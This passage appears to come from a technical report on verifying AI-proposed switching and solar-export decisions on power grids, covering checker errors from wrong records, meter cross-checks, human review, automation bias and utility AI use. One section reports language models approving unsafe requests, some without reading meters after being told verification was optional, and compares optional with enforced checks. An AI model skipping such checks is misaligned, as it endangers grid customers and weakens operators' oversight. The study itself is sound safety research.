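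Applying this to a whole feeder would be hard because of the number of possible switch combinations. Scarbro and Mangal's most rigorous method was too slow for the largest of their test problems. It also assumes that the effect of each action in each state is known exactly, so it would not cover a wrong line rating unless the possible ratings were part of the state.

### Wrong loads and ratings

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) measures how quickly a checker's performance deteriorates when its data are wrong. The test case is a transmission network with 14 buses, and the permitted actions are changing a generator's output, opening a line, cutting load and doing nothing. The checker's rule is

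release action a only if a is well formed and f(x, a) is in S.

Here x is the estimated state of the network, f(x, a) is the state that a simplified power flow predicts after action a, and S is the set of safe states. In a safe state, the network is connected, lines and generators are within their limits, and no more load has been cut than the rules allow. If an action fails the test, the system does not carry it out and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller.

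Rafy proves that no released action can lead to an unsafe state under three assumptions: every command goes through the checker, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the prediction is exact. A utility can satisfy the first two by controlling access to its equipment, but it can't fully satisfy the third because its measurements and records always contain some error.

The proposals came from a random generator, not a language model. In 500 trials that represented an attack on the model, Rafy set the generator to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time. The generator made 421 unsafe proposals, and the checker released none of them. However, the checker used the same equations, loads and ratings that determined which proposals counted as unsafe. The result therefore shows that the program follows its own rule, and any correctly written checker would have done much the same.

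The more useful experiment made the true network differ from the checker's copy. In one version, each bus's true load differed from its measured value by a random amount up to a set limit. In the other, every line's true rating was a set percentage below its modelled rating.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions approved with load errors | Unsafe actions approved with rating errors |
|---|---|---|
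| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Rating errors caused more problems than load errors because they were all in the same direction. If true ratings are 20% below the modelled ones, a line that the checker puts at 100% of its rating is really at 125%. Load errors partly cancel out. If 32 equal loads on a feeder each have an independent random error of up to 20% either way, the typical error is about 11.5% for one load but only about 2% for their total.

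Real load errors may not cancel so well. On a hot evening, every load on a feeder may be 20% above its forecast, which puts the current at the start of the feeder about 20% above forecast too. This is similar to a rating error of 17%, so the load column in the table may be too optimistic for errors with a common cause.

The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to a distribution network. Rafy made up the line ratings for the experiment, and the checker ignored voltages and always had the correct switch positions. The percentages also depend on how many proposals are close to a limit, since a checker with inaccurate line ratings will still detect that an action splits the network.

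Lowering every modelled rating by 20% would have caught all the rating errors in this experiment. But it would also block safe actions wherever the recorded ratings are right, and a utility rarely knows in advance how large its errors are.

### Wrong records on a distribution feeder

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tests specific record errors on a 123-bus distribution feeder. The decision is whether groups of solar units may export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The study does not involve switching, but Xia's checker, like a switching checker, has to predict voltages from a network model and compare them with a limit, here 1.05 per unit.

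Xia simulated a true feeder with 26 solar installations and gave the checker a separate model of it built from records. The checker estimated the feeder's present state from a few sensors, reports from the solar units and load forecasts, then calculated the voltages that would result from approving the request. It also ran a standard statistical test for measurements that do not fit the network model. A separate program with access to the true feeder determined whether each request was safe.

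All the requests were deliberately difficult. Safe requests brought the highest true voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495 per unit, and unsafe ones brought it to between 1.0505 and 1.065. With correct records, the checker approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones.

When the records put one solar unit on the wrong phase, the checker approved 42% of unsafe requests. It approved 24% when a branch line's impedance was 60% higher than recorded. It approved 14% when a voltage regulator, a transformer that raises or lowers the voltage in small steps, was set one step higher than reported. In the earlier example, where the model makes an unsafe proposal in 10% of cases, a miss rate of 42% would raise unsafe approvals from 0.3% to 4.2% of cases, even if the wrong phase record had no effect on the model.

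*Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) supports this ranking of the errors. On a low-voltage network, assigning customers to the wrong phase reduced the accuracy of the estimated voltages more than errors in line impedance did.

Xia also tested a wrong switch status, the error most relevant to reconfiguration. One section of the feeder was drawing power through a tie while the records showed the normal configuration. Without the statistical test, the checker approved 44% of unsafe requests. With the test it approved none, but it also rejected every safe request, because the measurements no longer fitted the network model. During an outage, such a checker would block all switching until someone found the wrong record.

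Detection also depends on where the sensors are. Xia's feeder had power sensors at four automated switches, and the wrong record concerned a whole section. A wrong status for a switch on a small branch without sensors might change the measurements too little to fail the test.

### Checking against independent meters

Xia's remedy is to recalculate the part of the prediction that matters from evidence the original checker did not use. For each request, the new checker reads four customer meters where the model predicts the largest voltage rise. It requires at each of them that

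measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 1.05.

Suppose the network model estimates a customer's present voltage at 1.038 per unit and predicts a rise of 0.010. The original checker calculates 1.048 and approves the request. If the meter reads 1.042, the new checker calculates 1.052 and rejects it.

Merely testing whether the meters agree with the model worked much less well. In the example, the two differ by 0.004, which is slightly more than a typical meter error of 0.003, so the difference could easily be chance. The test reduced unsafe approvals from 42% to 40% when a phase label was wrong, and made no difference when a line impedance was wrong.

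The predicted rise can also be wrong, since it comes from the same network model. The new checker therefore applies half or a quarter of the requested change first and compares the measured rise with the predicted one. Any constant error in a meter cancels, because the checker subtracts one of that meter's readings from another. The table shows the share of unsafe requests approved with each method.

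| Error in the records | Original checker | With meter readings | With a partial step | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar unit on the wrong phase | 42% | 28% | 21% | 12% |
| Branch impedance too low | 24% | 12% | 23% | 10% |
| Regulator setting one step too low | 14% | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| Inverter's voltage control recorded as on but actually off | 12% | 3% | 12% | 3% |

The meter readings nearly eliminated the regulator problem, because that error mainly affects the present voltage, which a meter can measure directly. Phase errors were harder to catch because the meters' phase labels come from the same records. The checker may therefore add the voltage rise predicted for one phase to a reading from another.

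Small steps also produce weak evidence. Each meter reading has a random error of about 0.1%, so the difference between two readings has an error of about 0.14%. If the full change would raise the voltage by 0.4% more than predicted, a quarter step would raise it by only 0.1% more, which is hard to distinguish from noise. A larger step makes the discrepancy easier to detect but is more likely to push the voltage over the limit during the test.

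With correct records, the full method rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the original checker. Every safe request was within 1% of the limit, and most of those rejected were very close to it. With the meter readings alone, the checker rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it. Requests further below the limit would almost always pass. More accurate meters would also help, although reading meters on demand takes minutes.

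A simple safety margin did surprisingly well against these ordinary errors. When Xia lowered the voltage limit by 0.5%, the original checker approved 13% of unsafe requests with a wrong phase label and none with the other three errors in the table. It also rejected 51% of safe requests, but only because all the safe requests were so close to the limit. On a feeder that normally stays well below its limits, a margin may be the simpler solution. It does have a drawback where capacity is tight. One utility told EPRI that large margins can lead planners to cancel planned work or refuse load transfers, causing avoidable outages.

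Independent readings have a clearer advantage against deliberately falsified measurements, which deceived the original checker far more often than ordinary record errors did.

Xia's method would need changes before a utility could use it for switching. The meter check would be easy to reuse, since a program can add the predicted change to a measured voltage for any action. But an operator cannot close a switch halfway. The nearest equivalent to a partial step is to close a tie before opening another line, the order that Badran and colleagues require. Closing the tie should bring the voltages at its two ends together. If the readings do not change as predicted, the operator can stop before opening the second line, while every customer still has power. Xia did not test this, and it would not protect against the dangers of closing the tie, such as energizing a damaged line.

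### Optional and required checks

Xia also tested whether language models would look for independent evidence themselves. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had tools to estimate the network's state, predict a request's effect, read up to 12 meters and try one partial step. They could then approve the request in full or in part, reject it, or refer it to a person.

The language models were not required to read a meter, but they did so in 89% to 100% of cases. In the 23 unsafe requests with a wrong phase label, a simple script that relied on the network model violated the voltage limit 13 times, Haiku four times, Sonnet once and Opus never. So the language models did not just repeat the checker's mistakes, at least when they had other evidence. They were also more cautious than necessary. In safe cases with correct records, they allowed 68% to 76% of the requested extra output, while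 the new checker combined with that script allowed 96%.

Written instructions were not a reliable substitute for a checker. After Xia added the checking rules to the prompt, violations with wrong phase labels changed to one for Haiku, four for Sonnet and two for Opus. These numbers are too small to show whether the instructions helped or hurt. A script that followed the written rules exactly produced six violations, because rules simple enough for a prompt were less precise than the checker's statistical tests.

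A note saying that verification was not required could also make the models less cautious. In another 29 unsafe cases, the measurements hid the danger and the request included such a note. Haiku approved two of these requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none in full.

In a final experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the complete checker as a tool. In the optional version, the simulated network carried out whatever the model decided. In the required version, it carried out an approval only if the checker had accepted exactly the same settings. Each model handled 298 cases in each version, including 164 unsafe requests.

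| Proposer | Used the checker when optional | Violations when optional | Violations when required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 | 14 |
| Script that never uses the checker | 0% | 72 | 0 |

Requiring the check did not make the language models safer, because they nearly always used it anyway. The small increases could easily be chance. Almost all the models' violations came from settings the checker had accepted, mostly with a wrong phase label and after a quarter step. Of the 135 settings it accepted after a quarter step, 44 were unsafe, compared with one of 119 after a half step. Part of this difference is probably because the checker uses the smaller step when voltages are already close to the limit. For these two models, better phase records or a more informative test would have prevented more violations than stricter enforcement.

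The requirement is meant to block requests that the checker has not accepted. It blocked all of the script's requests, both safe and unsafe, because the script never obtained the checker's acceptance. With the check required, the extra solar output that the models allowed fell by five percentage points for Haiku and two for Sonnet, and neither change was statistically significant. This small reduction is worth accepting because a different model or prompt could make skipped checks much more common than they were here.

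## Evidence on human review

A utility can require an operator to approve every proposal that passes the automated checker. The benefit of this review depends on how many mistakes the checker misses. In an earlier example, 10% of a language model's proposals were unsafe, and the checker missed 3% of the unsafe ones. Suppose the checker also rejects 3% of safe proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals, it would pass 873 safe ones and 3 unsafe ones to the operator. An operator who reviews ten a day would see an unsafe proposal about once a month, among nearly 300 safe ones.

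A reviewer who recognized half of the unsafe proposals would halve the number released, but would need information that the checker did not have. If the checker missed an overload because of a wrong line rating, a reviewer who reads the same rating will probably approve the proposal too.

### How utilities control switching

Control rooms already have procedures for catching switching mistakes. In Snohomish PUD's *Transmission Switching Procedures (115kV)*, an employee submits a written request. A system operator reviews it, verifies the exact location and checks that the network's configuration can accommodate the request. The operator then opens the switch remotely or orders someone to open it by hand.

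EPRI's *Approaches to Error Avoidance* (2005), which draws on a survey of 24 utilities, recommends further checks. A second, independent person should review and sign each written switching order. Before operating anything, the field worker should walk through the job and verify the state of the equipment. When the operator gives a spoken instruction, the field worker should repeat it and the operator should confirm the repetition. The walk-through and the repetition can both catch the most common switching error, which is operating the wrong component.

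As extra protection for a crew working on a line, workers open every switch that could energize the line, disable each switch where possible, and attach a tag that forbids its use. Each crew has its own tags, in the field and on the control-room display, so a switch stays blocked until the last crew has finished.

Actual practice is less strict. *Switching Practices Survey* (Beare, 2000) covers 159 operating units at 133 North American utilities. Routine orders needed an average of 1.5 signatures, and 74% of the distribution units did not require a written order for emergency switching. Existing review is therefore weakest during storm restoration, when language models may be most useful. Remote switching also removes the check made by a field worker at the switch.

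The same survey reports errors per switching request. Among units with more than 365 requests a year, the 28 best reported between 0 and 1 error per 1,000 requests, and the 28 worst between 2.4 and 48. These figures are more than 25 years old, and each utility defined errors in its own way. They also include mistakes made in the field, so they do not show how many bad orders a second person caught. They are not directly comparable with a language model's error rate, because one request may involve many operations.

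A switching order can be wrong even after someone has signed it. SSEN, a British distribution company, lists mistakes in approved schedules and incorrect load calculations among its examples of erroneous operations. EPRI's *Switching Safety and Reliability (SSR)* (2026), a project description, warns that errors may remain undiscovered even when the error rate is low.

Beare also looked for practices that distinguished low-error units from high-error ones. Orders named the person who approved them in 86% of the low-error units and 64% of the high-error ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups reused prewritten orders about equally often. In each, about a third of the units did so wherever possible and a third never did. This is mildly encouraging for machine-drafted orders, although many respondents stressed that someone has to check a prewritten order every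 time it is used.

### Experiments with grid operators

The experiment most similar to human review of switching proposals predates the language-model systems by almost a decade. Burnham, Stamber and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)*, tested six operators from Green Mountain Power, Vermont's largest electric utility. Each worked alone through five simulated outages while a former operator played the field crews and other callers. In three of the outages, software proposed a restoration plan that the operator could accept or reject.

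In most cases, the operators used the plan as a guide for switching manually. Many disagreed with one part of a particular plan. The restoration times were not strong evidence that the plans helped, but the outages with plans differed from those without, and the operators had only just learned the software.

A software fault then sent one operator a plan for a different scenario, with switching in a completely unrelated place. The operator followed it and took several minutes to notice and begin correcting the changes. Judging by the list of discarded trials, this operator was highly experienced but did not know that part of the network well. The error was not subtle, though a single incident is not enough to estimate how often operators would miss one like it.

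Burnham and colleagues told the operators to restore power as safely and efficiently as possible, and many seemed to be racing. One operator navigated the software unusually well but sometimes acted so fast that they made mistakes. The slowest operator, the only one rated highly for both expertise and local knowledge, made sure to understand every suggested step. These are only observations of six people. The experiment did not vary the time available, so it cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of unfamiliar software.

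Transmission operators face similar pressure. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports on two sessions in which operators at TenneT, the Dutch and German transmission company, explained their reasoning aloud. As an overload comes closer, the forecast becomes more certain, but operators have less time to act on it. TenneT's GridOptions tool offers them several plans, with evidence for and against each, and according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), the tool leaves them in full control. Koster and colleagues write that this design makes operators less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little, but they do not measure either effect.

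Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of an approval step, but it involved no operators. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* describes the control-room assistant they built for a model of the Greek transmission network. The language model chooses from nine tools, three of which need the operator's approval. Each approval can be used once, applies only to the exact inputs shown, and expires after five minutes by default.

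In 1,416 runs with four language models, no tool that needed approval ran without it. When the researchers removed the approval step, all 45 requests for such tools went ahead unapproved, so the step does prevent unapproved use. However, a test program took the operator's place, and the three tools only run simulations and forecasts, so the experiment did not involve operating any switches.

The test program also did not check the content of what it approved. In 3 of 60 ordinary approval cases in the main experiment, the model proposed to simulate the outage of one line when the request named two. These cases still passed the approval test, which checked only whether the system had waited for permission. In another 11 of 310 queries, the model chose the wrong tool or inputs, such as a generation forecast for a question about load. Each answer named its source, so an attentive operator could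 have noticed the error. Mylonas and colleagues plan to use a simulated control room to test whether operators do notice such errors.

### Automation bias in other occupations

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes several older findings. In aviation research, people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their old habits.

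The judges' case suggests that the first weeks of a trial may be a poor guide to later behavior. Reliance can also increase over time. Burnham and colleagues expected the Vermont operators' confidence in the software to grow, and a reviewer who has seen hundreds of good plans may check the next one less carefully.

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than the best-known experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task, while all four without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. But experts with too many approvals to give can still start approving everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as the usual result of case-by-case approval at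 high volume.

Explanations from the language model are unlikely to solve this. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), text explanations seemed to help some people understand the system but did not reliably change how accurate they thought it was. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* points out that the model presents right and wrong numbers in the same confident format, so an operator cannot tell them apart without rerunning the trusted tool. For example, a fluent explanation for closing a tie switch does not show that the line's recorded rating is correct.

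A utility should therefore test its reviewers as well as its checker. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, recommends testing human review in general, including the timing of the review. In a control-room simulator, trainers could mix known bad proposals with good ones and count how many of each the reviewers reject.

Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes scoring the displays an operator opens after an event against an ideal list. The score is the number of displays that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If the ideal list has five displays and the operator opens four of them plus one other, the score is 4/6, or 67%. Recording which pages reviewers open when they check a plan would show how often they approve one without opening the page with the voltages. Fallon also proposes training operators on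 examples of a tool's correct and incorrect output, so that they learn where it tends to fail.

### What the reviewer may know

The best reason to keep a human reviewer is that they may know facts missing from the network model. A crew may report by radio that it has moved to another pole, a hospital may call to say its backup generator is failing, or an operator may remember that the records for one street have been wrong since the last storm.

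Temporary grounds are a particularly dangerous case. Crews connect a dead line to earth while they work on it, and energizing the line before they remove the connection causes a short circuit. In Beare's survey, only about half of the units included placing and removing portable grounds in their switching orders. A checker that relied on those orders would miss any grounds missing from them, but a human reviewer could call the crew to ask.

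People also overlook ground connections. Electricity Forum's *Hydro One releases details of May 27 power disturbance* describes how crews in Ontario energized 500,000-volt equipment while it was connected to ground, as they were returning it to service after maintenance. The protection isolated the fault and nobody was hurt. The company attributed the event to operator error.

A reviewer can also judge that it is too early to act. Burnham and colleagues give an example in which a storm damages two feeders, one after the other. The restoration software handles one fault at a time, so it moves customers from the first feeder onto the line where the second fault then occurs. An operator who expects more damage waits 40 minutes for the storm to pass and plans for both faults together. The times are invented, so the example shows that waiting can be better but not how often it is.

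Reviewers should enter what they know into the program as soon as possible. Once someone has entered a crew's location and locked the switches around it, the checker will reject every plan that uses those switches, even after the next shift change. The system of Warrier and colleagues already lets operators enter blocked roads and longer repairs. The reviewer still has to notice what nobody has entered, and choose between customers when no rule ranks them.

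On the other hand, a reviewer is a poor substitute for the graph search. Here are the open lines in two proposals for the 33-bus feeder:

- 7–8, 10–11, 14–15, 25–29, 32–33
- 10–11, 13–14, 14–15, 25–29, 32–33

The first list is the valid tree from earlier, and the second is the faulty version with a dead bus and a loop. A careful reader might notice that bus 14 appears twice in the second list, but would need a map of the whole feeder to find the loop. Nobody could estimate the lowest voltage from either list.

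### What the review screen should show

No published experiment seems to have compared screens for reviewing switching plans, so a screen's design has to follow from what reviewers can and cannot do. The table lists what a screen could show for the valid tree. The line loading and data ages are made up.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Switches that change | Close 8–21, 9–15, 12–22 and 18–33; open 7–8, 14–15, 10–11 and 32–33 |
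| Order of steps | Close 8–21, open 7–8, close 9–15, open 14–15, and so on; one temporary loop after each closing |
| Lowest voltage | 0.938 per unit at bus 32 (now 0.913; limit 0.95) |
| Highest loading | 92% of the rating, on line 2–3 |
| Failed or borderline checks | Eight buses below 0.95: 16, 17, 18 and 29 to 33 (bus 16 by less than 0.001) |
| Age of the data | Switch positions 2 minutes; loads 15 minutes; crew locations 40 minutes |

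A map should highlight the eight switches that change, since the other 29 lines stay the same. The order of steps matters because closing a tie switch briefly joins two parts of the network. The *Distribution Network Operation Manual* from TasNetworks, Tasmania's network company, has separate procedures for connecting feeders this way.

In this example, the reviewer must decide whether to accept a configuration that fails the voltage check but improves on the present one. The screen needs to show both results for the reviewer to weigh them.

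Missing results need to be as prominent as other results. If a power flow does not converge, the assistant built by Mylonas and colleagues reports the result as unavailable, because a count of zero violations would look like a good result. It also warns when measurements are incomplete.

The acceptable age of the data depends on the situation. According to PNNL's *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (2024), US transmission operators must reassess reliability every 30 minutes. Data that is half an hour old is probably too old for a storm-damaged feeder where crews are operating switches by hand. An approval should also lapse if a switch position or a crew's tag changes before switching begins.

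Small changes to the written order can also help the field worker catch errors. Only 40% of the units in Beare's survey stated the expected position of each switch. With that information, a worker who finds a switch closed when it is listed as open knows to stop, whether the record is wrong or the worker is at the wrong switch. An EPRI study of switching forms concludes that poor layout is seldom the main cause of an error but is an avoidable contributor.

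The screen can also make approval less automatic. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) discusses interfaces that prompt people to think before they accept a recommendation. For example, the reviewer might have to mark where each crew is working before the approval button appears. This takes time, so it makes most sense for plans that would energize a dead line.

### Releasing plans without review

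The arguments for removing the reviewer are speed and volume. Many utilities already let automatic equipment isolate a fault and transfer customers without human approval. In LARA's storm scenarios, the five-minute limit leaves more than four minutes to review one plan. But if 20 feeders need plans at once and each review takes three minutes, a single reviewer needs an hour. Customers then have to wait, or the reviewer starts approving plans without reading them. A hurried approval can do harm because others will believe that someone has checked the plan.

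This argument is weaker for a language model than for existing automation. Automatic transfer schemes follow a sequence that engineers worked out in advance for particular feeders, while a language model may propose a configuration that nobody has studied. Speed also matters only when customers are without power or equipment is in danger, so a plan to reduce losses can wait until the next morning.

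*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the type of oversight to the stakes. For switching, this could mean automatic release for a short list of transfers that engineers have already studied, if the switch position data is up to date, no crew is working on either feeder, and voltages and loadings are well within their limits. A conventional program could probably choose from such a list as well as a language model.

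All other plans would go to a reviewer, who needs enough time to find a mistake. The Vermont operator took several minutes to notice switching in an entirely wrong location, so a three-minute review might have ended too soon. If a utility cannot staff a longer review during a storm, it would do better to restrict what the model may propose than to hurry the reviewer.

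## Reports from utilities, railways and computer networks

No utility is publicly known to let a language model choose switch positions. This is weak evidence that none does, because utilities disclose little about their control rooms and might not announce a trial. They mostly describe using language models for customer service, forecasting and planning. Engineers in train control and computer networking have paired language models with programs that test what the models write, and some of their methods would suit a utility.

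### What utilities use AI for

Most of the reported uses are far removed from switching, so a mistake might send a tree-trimming crew to the wrong place but would not operate a switch. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the uses in New York. The trade publication Utility Dive adds that Consolidated Edison uses AI for mapping, and that the New York Power Authority uses it to analyze drone data for vegetation management.

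Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, plans to use generative AI to write first drafts of documents. It also plans to use AI agents, programs that carry out several steps without a person directing each one. It declined to tell Utility Dive which processes the agents would handle, but its finance chief said that people would remain accountable and continue to manage risk.

The same utility is working with Google on weather and load forecasts. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports savings of $20 million from dispatch optimization and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. The forecasting figure seems to be a possible cost, not a measured saving. According to Utility Dive, the finance chief said a one-degree error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and emergency power during a shortage in extreme weather could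 cost up to $100,000 an hour. A better forecast saves that money only in hours when the old forecast would have left the utility short of power.

Forecasts can also affect switching indirectly, since a checker that relies on a low forecast may approve an overload.

Other tools advise planners. National Grid and Portland General Electric use a platform from the start-up GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers. The platform combines generative AI with grid simulations, and Portland General Electric says it freed more than 80 megawatts. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for similar connection studies. Engineers have time to check such studies before they connect a customer.

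Real-time advice is closer to switching. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes US Energy Department funding for tools that would support operators in real time, but the funding is not evidence that any control room uses them.

The clearest example of AI acting on equipment is Emerald AI's software, which lowers a data center's power use at a utility's request by slowing, pausing or moving computing jobs. The company told Utility Dive that the software cut power by 20% at an Oregon site in simulated weather emergencies. In a British test, it cut the load by more than a third in under a minute. The utility and the data center agree on limits beforehand. The utility sets the largest reduction, the notice period, and how often events may occur and how long they may last, while the data center sets a minimum power level that protects its critical work.

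Silicon Valley Power, a California utility preparing a pilot with the same software, also wants full control of the breaker that can disconnect the data center. It calls this non-negotiable for customers who want a faster connection and extra capacity. The breaker is a simple backup for a complicated program, but an EPRI executive warned that suddenly losing a gigawatt-scale data center would cause many other problems on the grid.

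### Dispatch and work-ticket models in China

Chinese publications come closer to the switching task. *Construction of an Artificial Intelligence Model for Preventing Misoperations* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses operating errors in grid dispatching. Five of the six researchers work at the dispatch center of Guizhou Power Grid, a provincial company. They aim to use AI for checking. A trained model could be a useful addition, for example by flagging an unusual order, but it would not replace a graph search that proves whether every bus has supply.

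*A large language model for advanced power dispatch* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues) introduces GAIA, a fine-tuned model meant to help with adjusting and monitoring a power system and with black start, the process of restarting the system after a total blackout. *Key Technologies of Specialized Large Language Model* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers models built for operating distribution networks. Two of its researchers come from the China Electric Power Research Institute, but the paper is, by its own description, a prospective study and does not show that such a model is in service.

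A Chinese patent application, *Large-model-based auxiliary ticket handling method, equipment and medium for electric power system*, covers work tickets, the documents that authorize a crew to start a job. A language model extracts the safety measures from each ticket and turns them into structured data, which the system compares to find conflicts. This could let automated switching checks use facts about crews, which are often recorded in free text that a checker cannot use.

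Using a model to extract the list of switches from a ticket could also introduce errors. If a ticket lists two open switches that a crew is relying on and the model extracts only one, the checker may allow someone to close the other. A person should therefore compare the extracted list with the ticket before the checker uses it.

A patent application does not show that a system is in use, and none of the three papers shows that a utility relies on a language model for switching. No first-hand account of such a system has been found from State Grid or China Southern Power Grid, China's two largest grid companies.

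### New York's audit

On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission launched an inquiry into AI use at the state's gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026, Utility Dive). The commission said that the real extent of AI in utility operations was unclear, and told utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures. Its concerns include invented answers, configuration errors, cyberattacks and brittle performance.

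New York utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of AI each system uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says the first filings were due in 60 days, or mid-November. National Grid said it would provide the inventory.

The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with common governance frameworks. The comparison is useful, but a utility can have good procedures and still run a checker that doesn't test for loops.

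The order also defines AI very broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A conventional optimizer that recommends switch positions arguably qualifies, so counting the "AI systems" near the switches would not be very informative. It would be more useful to ask what equipment each system's output can affect, and which program or person checks the output first.

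### Reconstructing a decision

Investigating a failure requires a record of what a system did on a particular day, which an inventory of a utility's systems does not provide. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites an expert who believes that most utilities could not trace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them. This is one person's judgment, but Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

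An opinion article in Utility Dive gives a cybersecurity example with illustrative numbers. A monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, and an AI tool reduces them to 500 alerts. The utility may later have to justify ignoring the other 9,500 events, and the article argues that most utilities cannot.

A Netwrix survey of 1,889 organizations in 60 industries found that about three quarters were not fully overseeing what AI accounts did in their systems, although 41% said they let AI agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks. Netwrix sells software for managing such accounts, and the survey does not give separate figures for utilities.

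Switching should be easier to document than security monitoring because there are far fewer decisions. Suppose a line overloads an hour after operators carry out a plan that a language model wrote. Investigators would need:

- the exact text the model received, its version and settings, and its full reply
- the checker's version, the result of each test, and the network model and measurements as they were at that moment
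- what the reviewer saw and approved, and the time of each switch operation

With this record, they could rerun the checker and get the same result. They might find that the checker used an incorrect line rating, or that someone changed the plan after approval. If the utility had kept only the final switching order, it could not tell these causes apart.

It is harder to determine why the model produced a particular plan. Running it again may give a different plan, and the explanation it wrote may not reflect how it reached its answer. This matters less than it seems for most investigations, because the checker and the reviewer released the plan, and a utility can record exactly what information each was given.

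### A railway pipeline with written rules

The European Train Control System (ETCS) sets how far and how fast a train may go, partly using data sent by balises, which are transponders on the track. If an engineer enters a wrong distance or speed limit, the software can work as designed and still let a train go too fast. In 2019 a French high-speed train running under ETCS went through a set of points at 165 kilometers per hour, where the limit was 100. Sideways force grows with the square of speed, so it was about 2.7 times what it would have been at the limit. French investigators later recommended formal-proof tools, among others, for checking such data.

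Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, describe a pipeline for this at their company, Clearsy. B is a method for developing software with mathematical proofs, and the pipeline uses only its language of sets and logic. Engineers write each rule as a statement about the data, and a solver looks for counterexamples. One rule concerns balises in the same group on the same stretch of track. With x as the position in meters, it requires that

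if x(a) < x(b), then x(b) − x(a) ≥ 5.

For balises at 100, 103 and 110 meters, the solver would report the first two, which are only 3 meters apart.

The company has produced 82 rules and the program that converts track databases for the solver. Anthropic's Claude drafted the rules and helped write the conversion software, and people review its work. Claude can access the track database only through a fixed set of tools. It can propose changes, but the solver or the simulator must test them and a person must review them.

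In the main test, the engineers applied 42 rules to a track layout with deliberate errors. The solver found violations of seven rules, and each matched a planted error. Another 28 rules passed, and seven did not apply, such as a rule about loop length on a track without loops. The run took about five minutes. Lecomte and Germain do not say how many errors they planted in total, so the miss rate is unknown. On a small demonstration track with six balises, all three further rules passed.

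The solver reports "none" when a rule has no data to check, and a switching checker should do the same. If a local generator's record is missing, the checker cannot test that generator against its limits, and reporting a pass would be misleading.

The paper's main example of a caught mistake is a simulator scenario written by Claude, which was correctly formatted but which the simulator rejected. The paper's list of development problems shows that the file lacked two checksums, which the simulator uses to verify files. The rejection kept a bad file out, but it does not show that the pipeline would catch a believable but wrong speed limit. Reviewers and tools also caught errors in Claude's rules, including confused position measurements, but the paper gives no count of them.

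### The proposed editing system and its gaps

Lecomte and Germain also propose a system for everyday use. A signalling engineer would ask for a change in ordinary language, such as a corrected gradient on one route. The language model would look up the data and propose an edit, the solver would test the affected rules, and the engineer would confirm or reject the edit. A log would record every proposal with the solver's result. The system is still a plan, and its missing parts include the tools that would let the model start a check and explain a failure.

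Testing only the rules affected by a change suits railway data better than power network switching. Moving one balise changes its distance to a few neighbors, but closing a tie and opening another line can change the voltage at every bus on both feeders, so a switching checker should rerun the whole power flow.

The paper is most useful for its account of what the rules leave out. A solver, however reliable, cannot catch an error that breaks no written rule, so Lecomte and Germain list 147 rules from four ETCS specifications and state how many their pipeline covers.

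| Type of rule | Rules | Checkable from the track data |
|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | Yes (22 written so far) |
| Content of balise messages | 45 | No |
| Behavior of onboard equipment | 30 | No |
| Operating procedures | 19 | No |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | No |

The pipeline covers 15% of the list, or about half of the rules it could check. The other 60 of its 82 rules come from engineering practice, not the list. Trackside hardware and separate tests cover the missing rules on message encoding. But if an edit broke one of the 21 geometry rules missing from the pipeline, the solver would not detect the violation.

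A list like this one would also have shown that Grid-Agent, the system that tries switching plans on a copy of the network, has no loop test.

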